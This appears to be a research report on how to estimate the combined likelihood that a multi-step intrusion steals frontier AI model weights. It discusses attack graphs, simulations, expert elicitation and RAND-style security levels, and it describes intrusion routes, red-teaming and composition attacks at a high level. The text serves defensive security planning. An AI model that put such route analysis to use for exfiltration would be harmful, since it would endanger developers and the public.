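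Deleting an arrow removes the loop but makes the estimate too low. Without the arrow from Y to X, the estimate for X is 30%, because the calculation ignores attackers who broke into Y first. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason not to delete arrows, and adds that a security team reading the altered graph may miss a real route.

Homer and colleagues follow every route through the loop but stop when a route returns to a state it has already visited, so a state can't raise its own probability. Matthews and colleagues build a similar check into the calculation, so the analyst doesn't have to find or classify the loops first. They report reasonable running times on artificial graphs with 15,000 nodes, equivalent to at least 750 machines with five flaws each.

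Both methods assume that attackers never lose access, so returning to a machine they already hold gains them nothing and the calculation can ignore it. But if defenders evict an attacker from X, the attacker may use Y to get back in, and a calculation that stops at the second visit to X would miss this.

### Simulating how long an attack takes

Simulations that include time can represent an attacker who is evicted and returns, or who works on several steps at once. Kordy and colleagues trace one early version, the compromise graph, to 2006. It labels each phase of an attack with an estimated time to compromise, and analysts compare defences by how much they lengthen the fastest route. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), the estimate for each phase depends on the difficulty of exploiting the flaw and the attacker's skill.

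Later models give each attack step a probability distribution of times rather than a single figure. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) does this, and also lets defenders switch on measures that block particular steps. In each run, the simulation draws a time for every step. In *System Attack Modeling Techniques Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021), the attacker reaches the start of an OR step by the fastest available route, then spends the time the step itself takes. For an AND step, the attacker has to wait for the slowest of the required parts. The combined likelihood for a given period is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches the weights before the deadline.

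To add time to the four-route example, suppose each percentage is the chance of success within 30 days of continuous effort, and the rate of success is constant. A step with a 30% chance then takes 84 days on average, and one with a 20% chance takes 134 days. The attacker works on both ways in at once, and on both further steps as soon as it has a foothold. In the last two columns, the defenders find and remove the foothold after an average of 30 days. This case is simple enough to solve exactly, and a simulation would approach the same answers as the number of runs grew.

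| Length of operation | No eviction | Eviction, attacker can't return | Eviction, attacker can start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13.6% | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| 60 days | 36.7% | 22.6% | 25.8% |
| 180 days | 89.5% | 39.7% | 66.2% |

The original 22.4% is the chance of success with exactly 30 days for each stage. An attacker who can divide the same 60 days freely succeeds 36.7% of the time, because getting in on day 10 leaves 50 days to get the weights. The chance of success also depends on the length of the operation. RAND's amateurs have several days and its OC4 operations have a year, so a single probability per step leaves out much of the difference between them.

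The table also shows that a thorough clean-up, which prevents the attacker's return, makes almost no difference to a 30-day operation but reduces the chance of theft over 180 days from 66% to 40%.

These results depend on the assumed times, and little evidence exists to check them against. The constant rate fits one phase of Jonsson and Olovsson's student experiment, but it may not fit professional attackers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that the developers of CySeMoL, which estimates the probability of successful attacks on a company's systems, validated it against case studies and the judgement of security professionals. Agreement with security professionals shows that a model reproduces their judgement, which is useful when they are too busy to assess every network, but it doesn't show that their judgement is correct.

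### SaferAI's nine models

The models that Murray and colleagues published for SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, in December 2025 take a different approach. Instead of mapping one network in detail, they describe typical attacks on a whole class of targets. Their nine scenarios cover:

- phishing by OC1 attackers
- data breaches by OC2 attackers, and break-ins by OC2 groups that sell access to others
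- denial-of-service attacks, and ransomware against small and large companies, by OC3 attackers
- sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites by OC4 attackers
- espionage by OC5 attackers.

None of them is a theft of model weights, although the espionage scenario includes getting data out of the target.

Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is a combined likelihood. To estimate it, Murray and colleagues chose the relevant tactics from the 14 in ATT&CK, which are attacker goals such as getting in, moving between machines and getting data out.

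They considered attack trees and rejected them for three reasons. A tree for one representative network would not show how the effect of AI varies between networks. Data about specific network set-ups are scarce. A detailed tree might also need more expert estimates than anyone could collect, and its many conditional probabilities could fit the few available data too closely. These are good reasons when assessing thousands of unknown companies, but they are weaker for a developer assessing its own network, whose layout it already knows.

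Where a tactic combines several techniques, the models use AND, OR or CHOICE. OR assumes that the attacker can try every technique, whereas CHOICE allows only one per attack. For the two further steps in the four-route example, AND gives 9%, OR gives 51% and CHOICE gives 30%. Changing the second stage from OR to CHOICE would lower the total chance of theft from 22.4% to 13.2%. Using CHOICE avoids counting options that a small team has no time to try, but the OR formula still assumes that the techniques succeed independently.

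An attacker may use the same tactic several times, and Murray and colleagues ask experts for a single joint probability that covers all of those uses. A method that has worked once for moving between machines may work again, and a joint probability can account for this if the expert considers reuse. They acknowledge that a joint probability is also harder to estimate, because the expert has to imagine how many times the attacker will use the tactic and how the odds will change.

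From one tactic to the next, experts estimate the chance of success given that the previous tactic succeeded. This works if success at the previous tactic requires success at all the earlier ones, and if experts take those earlier successes into account. Considering only the latest success can lose information. In the example of soft and hard targets, the chances of success at the three steps were 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%. An expert who also used 82% for the third step would get 33.6%.

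The models then sample the estimates to produce a distribution for the total risk. Each run takes all its numbers from the same expert, so someone who is pessimistic about one tactic stays pessimistic about the others. Averaging each row first would remove this dependence between the estimates.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected annual losses were higher with AI at the level of October 2025 than if attackers got no benefit from AI. Losses were higher still with an AI that could complete every task in the two tests of hacking ability that the models used. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. Among the tactics, getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage tended to contribute most. Moving between machines and gaining higher privileges were also important in some models.

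In the other two scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large companies, losses were lower with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues suggest two causes. The language models that stood in for experts rated current AI tools as a possible hindrance to skilled attackers, and they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages. So at least part of the drop may come from the method rather than from AI.

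Human experts and language models both made estimates for only one scenario, which involved ransomware. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower, and the experts' estimates of the total increase could be more than ten times as large as the models'. The close match on probabilities is encouraging for calculating combined likelihoods, but it comes from a single scenario, and the experts may be wrong.

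The models leave out several features of combined intrusions. Each tactic either succeeds or fails, so a noisy success that puts the defenders on alert counts the same as a quiet one. Defenders don't adapt to attackers' use of AI. Each scenario also has only one sequence of tactics. This wouldn't matter in the four-route example, since every route has the same two stages and the model would give the correct 22.4%. But if an insider had an independent 5% chance of copying the weights directly, the true total would be 26.3%, and a single sequence couldn't include that route.

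### Where the probabilities come from

All of these methods need a probability for each step, but there is no good public source for these probabilities. Many attack-graph studies derive them from CVSS severity scores. Homer and colleagues convert the score's rating of exploit complexity into a probability of 90% for low complexity, 60% for medium and 20% for high. In one example, Muñoz-González and colleagues divide the exploitability score by 10, but lower a perfect score to 95% because no exploit is certain to work. They accept that CVSS doesn't measure the probability of success, but use it because they lack a better indicator. The conversions put flaws in a plausible order, but no record of successes and failures supports the percentages.

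Small errors in the inputs can matter more than the choice of method. In the four-route example, the chance of theft would be 37% if all four probabilities were ten percentage points higher and 10% if they were ten points lower. Learning and eviction changed the result by only about three points.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that security companies will observe anyone exploiting a flaw, anywhere, in the next 30 days. This differs from the probability that a particular attacker will succeed at a particular company. A famous flaw can score close to 100% even though that attacker would fail to exploit it there. A flaw that only a state knows how to exploit, and rarely uses, could score close to zero.

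Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the American standards agency NIST, combine a flaw's past EPSS scores into a new metric called LEV. It estimates the chance that someone has already exploited the flaw:

LEV = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × … × (1 − score n),

with one score for each 30-day period and a reduced score for an incomplete final period. One flaw in a WordPress plug-in never scored above 16% in any period, but its scores over 20 periods combine to an LEV of 70%. Low probabilities can add up over time, just as they can over several routes.

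The formula looks like the one for independent events, but Mell and Spring derive it from the chain rule. They argue that each EPSS score can be treated as the chance of exploitation given that nobody has exploited the flaw before, because EPSS doesn't use past exploitation as an input. Since exploitation in one period makes exploitation in the next more likely, they present LEV as a lower limit.

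That conclusion depends on what the scores mean. If a score is an average over flaws with and without a history of exploitation, positive dependence between periods makes the formula an upper limit, as it does for any set of related alternatives. Suppose each flaw in a group scores 5% in 20 successive periods. The formula gives each a 64% chance of being exploited. But if half of the flaws are useless to attackers and the other half have a 10% chance of being exploited in each period, attackers will exploit only 44% of the group. Mell and Spring say that the metric's margin of error is unknown and that NIST is looking for companies with the data to measure it.

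Combining EPSS scores across different flaws also requires an assumption about dependence. If a company has 50 flaws that each score 2%, the OR formula gives a 64% chance that someone will exploit at least one of them somewhere in the next month. The true figure would be lower if the same groups exploit many of the flaws together, and neither figure is the chance of a break-in at that company. When an attack route requires several flaws, multiplying their scores can understate the likelihood. Suppose two flaws each score 10% and attackers always exploit them as a pair, much as the exploit for the two Palo Alto Networks firewall flaws did. Multiplying gives 1%, but the chance of seeing both exploited is 10%.

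### Choosing a method for the available data

| What the analyst has | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A map of a few routes and a likelihood for each step, but nothing about dependence between alternatives | Fréchet limits at each stage | The range may be wide |
| Expert estimates of the main conditional likelihoods on those routes | A small graph, calculated by hand | It omits any route that nobody drew |
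| Estimates for stages of an attack across many kinds of target | A sequence of tactics, as in SaferAI's models | It has no alternative sequences |
| A full scan of one network's machines, flaws and permissions | A Bayesian attack graph, with exact inference for hundreds of nodes and approximate inference for thousands | The probabilities for each flaw are rough |
| Records of how long steps, detection and eviction take | A simulation of time | Few organisations have such records |

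For the four-route example, the first method gives a range of 9% to 30%. The ways in have a combined chance of 30% to 50%, and the further steps 30% to 60%, depending on how much their successes overlap. This range may be enough for a decision, because a developer that would pay for better protection at any risk above 5% doesn't need to know whether the risk is 22% or 25%.

A frontier developer knows far more about its own network than about its potential attackers. It can therefore scan the network for footholds and accounts that many routes share, then ask experts about the few routes that matter most. Before trying a more complex method, it should vary the inputs within the range the experts consider plausible. If this changes the result more than switching methods would, the developer will gain more from improving its estimates than from building a larger model.

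## How should experts be asked about steps that depend on one another?

Most of the conditional likelihoods in a combined estimate will have to come from experts, and what they can supply depends on the question.

### How RAND collected its ratings

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the 2024 report. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two people who studied insider threats. The first interviews were broad. RAND's list of opening questions covers important or neglected attack vectors, real examples and useful defences, but not sequences of attacks.

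RAND then asked the experts for feasibility estimates, showed them its tentative scores and invited corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. It encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, and most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some answered with ranges or in words, so RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average.

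This was a sensible use of busy people's time, but it doesn't show whether an expert who skipped a row agreed with the score or had no opinion. The tentative scores also gave experts a starting point for their answers. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% after the wheel gave 10 and 45% after it gave 65. RAND's tentative scores were much better informed than a random number, but they could still have kept experts who disagreed from moving far enough away from them.

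RAND also disregarded scores that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a vector that several of its members had already used. That is reasonable, but it mostly corrects scores that are too low, because a lack of recorded successes doesn't prove that a score of 5 is wrong.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a more structured method for the 2026 report on algorithmic insights. Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. They received worksheets two weeks before the workshop, and the researchers interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts judged each vector either feasible or not feasible, and the researchers combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale. To find security levels that were too weak or too strong, the researchers calculated "gap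 scores", which compare what attackers can do with how well defences would work.

Scores built from yes-or-no answers may not measure likelihood. Suppose all 20 experts think a vector has a 30% chance of success and therefore call it feasible. If the final score follows the share who said yes, the vector gets a 5, whereas the 2024 scale would give it a 2. The conversion from answers to scores is hard to check because another chapter says the experts rated vectors from 1 to 5, and the appendix it cites for the full scores is listed on the contents page as being about compartmentalization.

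A different mix of experts could also have produced a different consensus in the 2026 study. Some experts with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against state attackers.

### How people misjudge combinations

Asking experts about a whole route would let them allow for dependence, but people make predictable mistakes about combined events. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles, some on a single event and some on a series. Tversky and Kahneman describe three of the bets:

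| Bet | True chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing each one | 48% |
| Draw one red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing each one | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and not adjusting it enough. People therefore overestimate the chance that every event in a series happens and underestimate the chance that at least one does. The true chances are so close that these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

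One step of an intrusion can make the next easier, which experiments with marbles don't capture. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom tested events with and without causal links. People used different strategies in different situations, but all of these strategies led them to overestimate the probability of the events occurring together.

A reader considering a route through several vectors rated 4 will probably put the chance of completing it too close to the chance for a single vector. A reader who sees the amateurs' 28 ratings of 1 will probably underestimate the chance that at least one of those vectors works. Experts can make the same mistakes when rating a single vector. They may overestimate the chance that weakness, ability and willingness are all present, as each rating requires. For a vector such as social engineering, which an attacker can try in many ways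 and on many people, they may underestimate the chance that at least one attempt works.

Experts who guess the chance that a whole route succeeds therefore tend to overestimate it, while multiplying separate ratings for each step underestimates it when success at one step makes success at others more likely. Nobody knows the size of either error well enough to assume that the two cancel out.

### How people overlook what a list omits

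A table of vectors also affects what experts think about. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, gives the details. One group of students saw six named categories of problem and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the named categories missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category. People who noticed the omissions should have moved the missing categories' share to "all other problems".

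| Who saw a shortened diagram | Missing categories | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Professional mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Although the instructions had warned that the named categories probably didn't cover everything, the students mostly moved the missing share to the categories they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did little better. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start.

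A table of vectors could mislead its readers in the same two ways, by making the listed vectors seem to account for too much of the risk and by making the total risk seem too low. RAND warns that unknown vectors exist, but the car experiment suggests that a warning isn't enough. RAND's table also omits every combination of vectors.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this mistake. They concluded that a major cause is that people judge likelihood by what comes easily to mind. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

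How a list is divided into categories also affects how important each one seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a category seemed more important when they presented it as two. RAND's table has seven rows for unauthorised physical access and one for social engineering, which could make physical attacks seem more important than they are.

Before experts give any numbers, they should name routes that are missing from the list. They should also look for single events that would defeat several defences at once, because experts can miss these even when the stakes are high. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran close together.

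### Four questions about one route

In one three-step route, the attacker deceives an employee and takes control of a laptop, uses the laptop to take over an engineer's account, and copies the weights out through that account. An analyst can ask experts about this route in four ways.

| Form of question | Example | What the answer can include | Main weakness | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
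| Step alone | How likely is the attacker to take over an engineer's account? | An average over everything that might have happened before | Hides how the steps depend on one another | One per step |
| Step given the state | The attacker controls an employee's laptop and nobody has noticed. How likely is it to take over an engineer's account? | Help from earlier steps, and what their success suggests about the attacker | The expert has to imagine the state fully | One per step on each route |
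| Whole route | How likely is the attacker to get the weights this way? | Every dependence on the route that the expert thinks of | Probably too high, and doesn't show which step matters | One per route |
| Any route | How likely is the operation to get the weights at all? | Second attempts, shared footholds and routes nobody listed | Probably too low, and doesn't show which defence would help | One per class of attacker |

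RAND's table has 190 ratings of steps taken alone, one for each combination of 38 vectors and five classes of attacker. Asking about each vector given success with each of the others would take 1,406 questions for a single class. But a developer that chose five routes of four steps each and worried about two classes of attacker would need only 40 questions about individual steps given the state of the attack, ten about whole routes, and two about whether any route would succeed. SaferAI's joint question for each tactic is a compromise, since it covers repeated uses of the tactic without listing them.

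A question about a step in a given state works only if every expert imagines the same state. The question should specify the attacker's access and tools, the time left and what the defenders know. If the attacker could try something else after a failure, the question should also specify what happens then.

Mathematically equivalent questions can produce very different answers. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses and accidents were. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with a condition would die, and another estimated how many survived for each person who died. For heart attacks, the first group's answers implied 13,011 deaths per 100,000 and the second group's implied 131. The true figure was 16,250. An analyst who words a question only one way can't tell how much the wording affected the answer.

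### Checking the answers against one another

Suppose one expert gives these answers for the imagined route:

| Form of question | Answers | Implied chance of completing the route |
|---|---|---|
| Step alone | 50%, 40%, 30% | 6% if the steps are independent |
| Step given the state | 50%, 60%, 50% | 15% |
| Whole route | 25% | 25% |
| Any route | 20% | At most 20% |

If an expert rates an operation as more likely to succeed by one particular route than by at least one route of any kind, the two answers can't both be right, because success by that route already counts as success by some route. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, conclude from two studies that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its parts. They also ruled out the explanation that people read it as "A or B, but not both".

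The expert's estimate of 25% for the whole route also conflicts with the chain rule, which gives 50% × 60% × 50% = 15%. The expert may have overestimated the whole route, or may not have raised the estimates for later steps enough to account for success in the earlier ones. Showing the expert both figures and asking which answer to change is better than averaging them, which would hide the conflict, because the cause may be a dependence that nobody had written down.

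The analyst should also check the answers about the engineer's account. By the expert's own figures, the attacker deceives an employee and then takes over the account in 30% of operations (0.5 × 0.6). The step-alone answer is 40%, so the other 10% must come from the half of operations in which the deception fails. That implies a 20% chance of taking over the account without the laptop, and the analyst can ask whether the expert believes that figure. A step-alone answer of 25% would have been impossible because it is lower than the 30% for operations in which both steps succeed.

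Answers can pass such checks and still be wrong. An analyst could, for example, rearrange the formula for overlapping vectors into another check:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

If two independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% and the chance of at least one is 75%. An expert who makes the usual mistakes of overestimating the first figure and underestimating the second might answer 35% and 65%. Both answers are off by ten points, but they add up to 100%, as the correct ones do, so this check would not reveal the errors.

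### Using exercises and red teams

Tests of a developer's own systems can give experts firmer evidence to start from. In RAND's benchmark for SL3, an outside red team (a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission) receives employee credentials to test insider threats. At SL4, a team starts from the server or secure environment that holds the weights and looks for ways to get information out. Both tests start partway along a route, so their results are directly relevant to questions about a step given the state the attacker has already reached.

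Red teams usually make too few attempts to settle the question. A team with a 45% chance of success at each attempt will still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures don't rule out a chance that high. Twenty failures in a row would be about as unlikely for a team with a 14% chance at each attempt, provided the attempts were independent. They may not be if the same people keep using the same methods.

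Giving testers access also removes some information about skill, because skilled attackers are more likely to gain a foothold. In the four-route example with skilled and less skilled attackers, half of all attackers are skilled, but 72% of those who gain a foothold are. The average chance of success at each further step is therefore 39% for attackers who gained their own foothold, compared with 30% for randomly chosen attackers who were given one. Experts should know how skilled the red team was and adjust its results for the attackers they have in mind.

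At SL3 and above, RAND also wants red teams to test each independent security layer separately. These tests show how often each layer fails, but not how often one attack would defeat several layers. A developer should therefore also record which weaknesses would have let the red team through more than one layer.

A tabletop exercise is cheaper because nobody has to break in. The American defence department has a guide to an exercise called the Cyber Table Top (DoW, 2026). According to DTE&A's *Cyber Table Top Methodology in Test and Evaluation*, participants discuss attacks on a system in a kind of war game and then analyse the risks to its mission. CISA's *Cyber Table Top Facilitator* describes red, blue and white teams that include the system's users. An AI developer could use a similar exercise to find out which steps have to come first, which accounts several routes share and who would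 notice an intruder. The discussion wouldn't produce a success rate, but it would help experts imagine the same state.

The exercise could also make an unlikely attack seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing a rare hazard can increase its perceived risk whatever the evidence shows. The organisers should collect estimates before and after the exercise and ask for a reason whenever one changes. An expert who raises an estimate should have a reason such as a newly discovered shared password, not just a vivid story.

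### Reporting a range

If the experts can't agree on how the steps depend on one another, the developer should report a range and the assumption behind it. The separate answers of 50%, 40% and 30% are compatible with any chance from 0 to 30% for the whole route. If the experts agree that success at one step never makes the others less likely, the range narrows to 6–30%. Their answers about each step given the state might narrow it further, to 10–20% for example, but that range would reflect disagreement between experts rather than ignorance about dependence. The developer should report the two ranges separately, because more questions about the steps could reduce the ignorance about dependence, while resolving the disagreement may need new evidence. It should also list the routes that neither range covers.

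Each expert's own range will probably be too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people give ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, the value falls outside them about 30% of the time. Slovic and colleagues describe the same mistake among seven internationally known engineers, who predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

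It may help to ask for the same estimate in two ways. Tversky and Kahneman had one group give limits they were 90% sure the true value would not pass, for quantities such as the distance between New Delhi and Beijing. A second group saw the first group's typical limits and judged how likely the true value was to stay within each limit. Their median answer was 75% (odds of 3 to 1) instead of 90%. The first group was too confident and the second not confident enough, so Tversky and Kahneman suggested that combining the methods might give better ranges. For an intrusion, an analyst could ask, "Out of 100 such operations, what number of successes are you 90% sure they would not exceed?" and later, "How sure are you that no more than 30 would succeed?"

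The developer should also keep each expert's answers together, especially for OC4 and OC5, where RAND's experts disagreed most. If half the panel thinks a state would succeed 5% of the time and the other half thinks 60%, reporting both estimates would show the developer that it needs to find out why they differ.

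## What would combined likelihoods change in security levels for model weights?

A developer could use a combined likelihood to judge whether its defences would stop a whole operation. RAND defines its security levels in those terms, but it chose the protections for each level partly by looking at vectors one at a time. A developer could therefore have every protection the ratings call for and still be exposed to an operation that combines vectors.

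### The threshold rule

RAND's rule puts a measure against a vector in the lowest security level whose matching attacker class has a rating above 1 for that vector. Individual zero-days are rated 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2, so measures against them start at SL2. Candidate placement is rated 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4, so measures against it start at SL4.

Under the rule, many of the 38 vectors in Nevo and colleagues' table have no required measure at the lower levels. The last three columns give the chance that at least one of the vectors without a required measure helps an attacker of the matching class, if the vectors are independent and each has the chance shown.

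| Level | Vectors whose measures enter here | Vectors still without one | At 5% each | At 10% each | At 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | 28 | 76% | 95% | Over 99% |
| SL2 | 5 | 23 | 69% | 91% | Over 99% |
| SL3 | 14 | 9 | 37% | 61% | 87% |
| SL4 | 8 | 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| SL5 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

The nine vectors without a measure at SL3 are intentional backdoors in the access control system, model extraction (reconstructing a model through its public interface), side-channel attacks, evading physical access controls, penetrating hardware security, armed break-ins, military takeover, candidate placement and pressure on the company as a whole. RAND's count of eight may leave out military takeover, which is rated 1 until OC5.

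The 20% column is at the top of RAND's lowest band, so all three columns are compatible with a rating of 1 in every row. If the dependence between the nine vectors is unknown, the chance that at least one helps the attacker could be anywhere from 10% to 90% in the 10% case. Equal chances are also unrealistic. A criminal gang has almost no chance of carrying out a military takeover, but setting that vector to zero and leaving the other eight at 10% only lowers the estimate that assumes independence from 61% to 57%.

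The 61% shows that rating nine attack vectors "likely infeasible" one at a time doesn't justify calling the whole group infeasible. It doesn't estimate how often SL3 would fail, and none of these figures is the probability of theft, because the ratings assume a target at SL1 and count an attack as a success if it helps the attacker, even if no weights are stolen.

The opposite problem appears at SL5, where every vector has a measure. The rule covers whether a measure is present but not how well it has to work. If each measure left its vector a 5% chance of working and the vectors were independent, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one of the 38 would work.

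### RAND's adjustment for combinations

As well as applying the rule, RAND considered how security measures interact, the need for several layers of defence, and other factors that don't depend on particular vectors. It worked these into the levels by repeatedly consulting experts, a process it describes as "general engagement with expert feedback" rather than a strict formula.

As a result, SL3 includes some protection against the nine vectors. Limits on the number of queries per account slow down model extraction. Every path from a public space to the servers must pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints, which makes it harder to evade access controls. The company checks every employee's background and screens those with access to the weights again every six months, which makes it harder to place an agent. But the SL3 list has nothing aimed specifically at side-channel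 attacks, for which protection starts at SL4.

The most important addition is the requirement for two independent security layers, which RAND defines as layers that should each remain secure "even if all other layers are completely undermined". If either layer fails when tested, the whole system's security counts as having failed. This test is demanding because it measures a conditional likelihood. Suppose attackers get through the outer layer 20% of the time and, once they control it completely, get through the inner layer 20% of the time. By the chain rule, they get through both 4% of the time, even if the outer layer contains information that helps with the inner one.

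The 4% figure is too low if the layers share a weakness that the test misses, such as a common supplier, or if the testers are less skilled than the attackers who would get that far. If half of the attackers who defeat the outer layer can also defeat the inner one, both layers fail 10% of the time. RAND sets no maximum failure rate for a layer, so two companies could meet the requirement and still have very different chances of theft.

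SL3 also calls for advanced red-teaming, in which an elite outside team receives substantial funding, the system's design and code, and any other access it needs to test a particular part. Such a team can look for combinations of attack vectors that are missing from the table. In its reasoning for SL3, RAND similarly tells defenders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities.

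These additions answer much of the objection to the threshold rule, since they show that RAND accounted for attackers who use more than one vector. But nobody outside the process can check whether the adjustment was large enough. The report doesn't identify which measures the experts added because of combined attacks, which routes they had in mind or how much risk they thought would remain. The experts also agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones matter most. A developer that leaves out one measure therefore can't tell how much of its protection against combined attacks it has lost.

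The experts' adjustment is also hard to update. If AI tools raised the amateurs' rating for zero-days from 1 to 2, anyone could reapply the threshold rule and move the measures from SL2 to SL1, but revising the adjustment would require consulting experts again. The lack of a formula is reasonable for rough guidance, which is how RAND presents the levels, rather than as a complete standard. It is a more serious weakness when a company or regulator treats a level as proof that a class of attacker would fail.

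### How current frameworks set their targets

The published frameworks mostly set targets by class of attacker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" about the harm that misuse or theft of their models could cause. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the argument covers individuals and small teams, and developers would need precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. The exact standard depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime.

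An argument about theft as an outcome can account for combined routes more easily than a list of vectors can. However, the policy sets no maximum chance of theft, and a developer could make its argument by citing SL4 without estimating that chance. Anthropic also separates these recommendations from its own plans and says it can't commit to following them unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Under the current version, a high combined likelihood would not automatically require a pause.

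Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which are supposed to assess how well its protections work and how much risk remains. These reports could include a combined likelihood without a change to the policy. The company could publish the likelihood and the main assumptions behind it but withhold the intrusion routes, which would be useful to attackers.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 2027, because Anthropic sees security as depending on the weakest link. But a count of completed improvements is a poor measure of the weakest link. Suppose a company finishes 36 of 40 improvements, and each of the four remaining gaps independently gives an attacker a 10% chance of a useful gain. The attacker then has a 34% chance of gaining from at least one of them. The gaps might matter little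 if all four lay behind a strong shared barrier, so the developer needs to know which routes they open.

The other developers' commitments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also name classes of attacker, as do proposals for public standards. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends American standards to protect models from tampering, with three levels matched to attackers' capabilities. The upper two correspond to RAND's SL4 and SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, RAND's highest level.

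Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model. Their security levels for protecting techniques therefore assume that the weights already have suitable protection. A company that rated the theft of weights and the theft of techniques separately would miss this dependence.

The most detailed work on SL5 comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes its target from RAND's OC5 class and sets requirements control by control, as additions to an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware.

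Several of those measures deal with combined attacks. Under the draft, the weights stay in isolated enclaves with physical limits on how fast data can leave, so that an attacker can't copy them out "even if other security measures fail". Links between sites use two encryption devices from different suppliers, which reduces the chance that one flaw defeats both. The draft also warns of "composition attacks", in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each authorised. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest checking the sequence of tasks a chip performs, or allowing only code that developers have verified to be safe separately and in combination.

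| Framework | How it sets the target | How it deals with whole routes |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Class of attacker | Expert adjustment, independent layers and red-teaming |
| Anthropic's recommendations for the industry | Class of attacker, with an argument about the resulting harm | Leaves the developer to cover them in its argument |
| Anthropic's security goal for July 2027 | Share of a list of improvements | Refers to the weakest link, but sets no limit for a route |
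| Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Class of attacker | Controls meant to hold after others fail |

Each of these targets is a description of the attacker, an argument or a list of work. Tests may provide evidence that a developer has met a target, but none of the targets is a measured chance that an attacker gets from the outside to the weights.

### A limit on combined likelihood

The most direct change would be to give each level a maximum chance of theft. A level that must "thwart most" operations, in RAND's phrase, could allow almost half of them to succeed. Whoever sets a numerical limit would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the limit applies to one operation or to a year. If each operation has a 10% chance of success and a company faces five independent operations in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 41%.

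Suppose the limit on the chance of theft is 10% per operation. In the earlier four-route example, where the attacker gets in through deception or a login flaw, each route is within that limit on its own, but the combined chance of theft is 22.4%, which exceeds it.

| Change to the defences | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Close the login flaw completely | 15.3% |
| Close either further step completely | 13.2% |
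| Stop all deception of employees | 10.2% |
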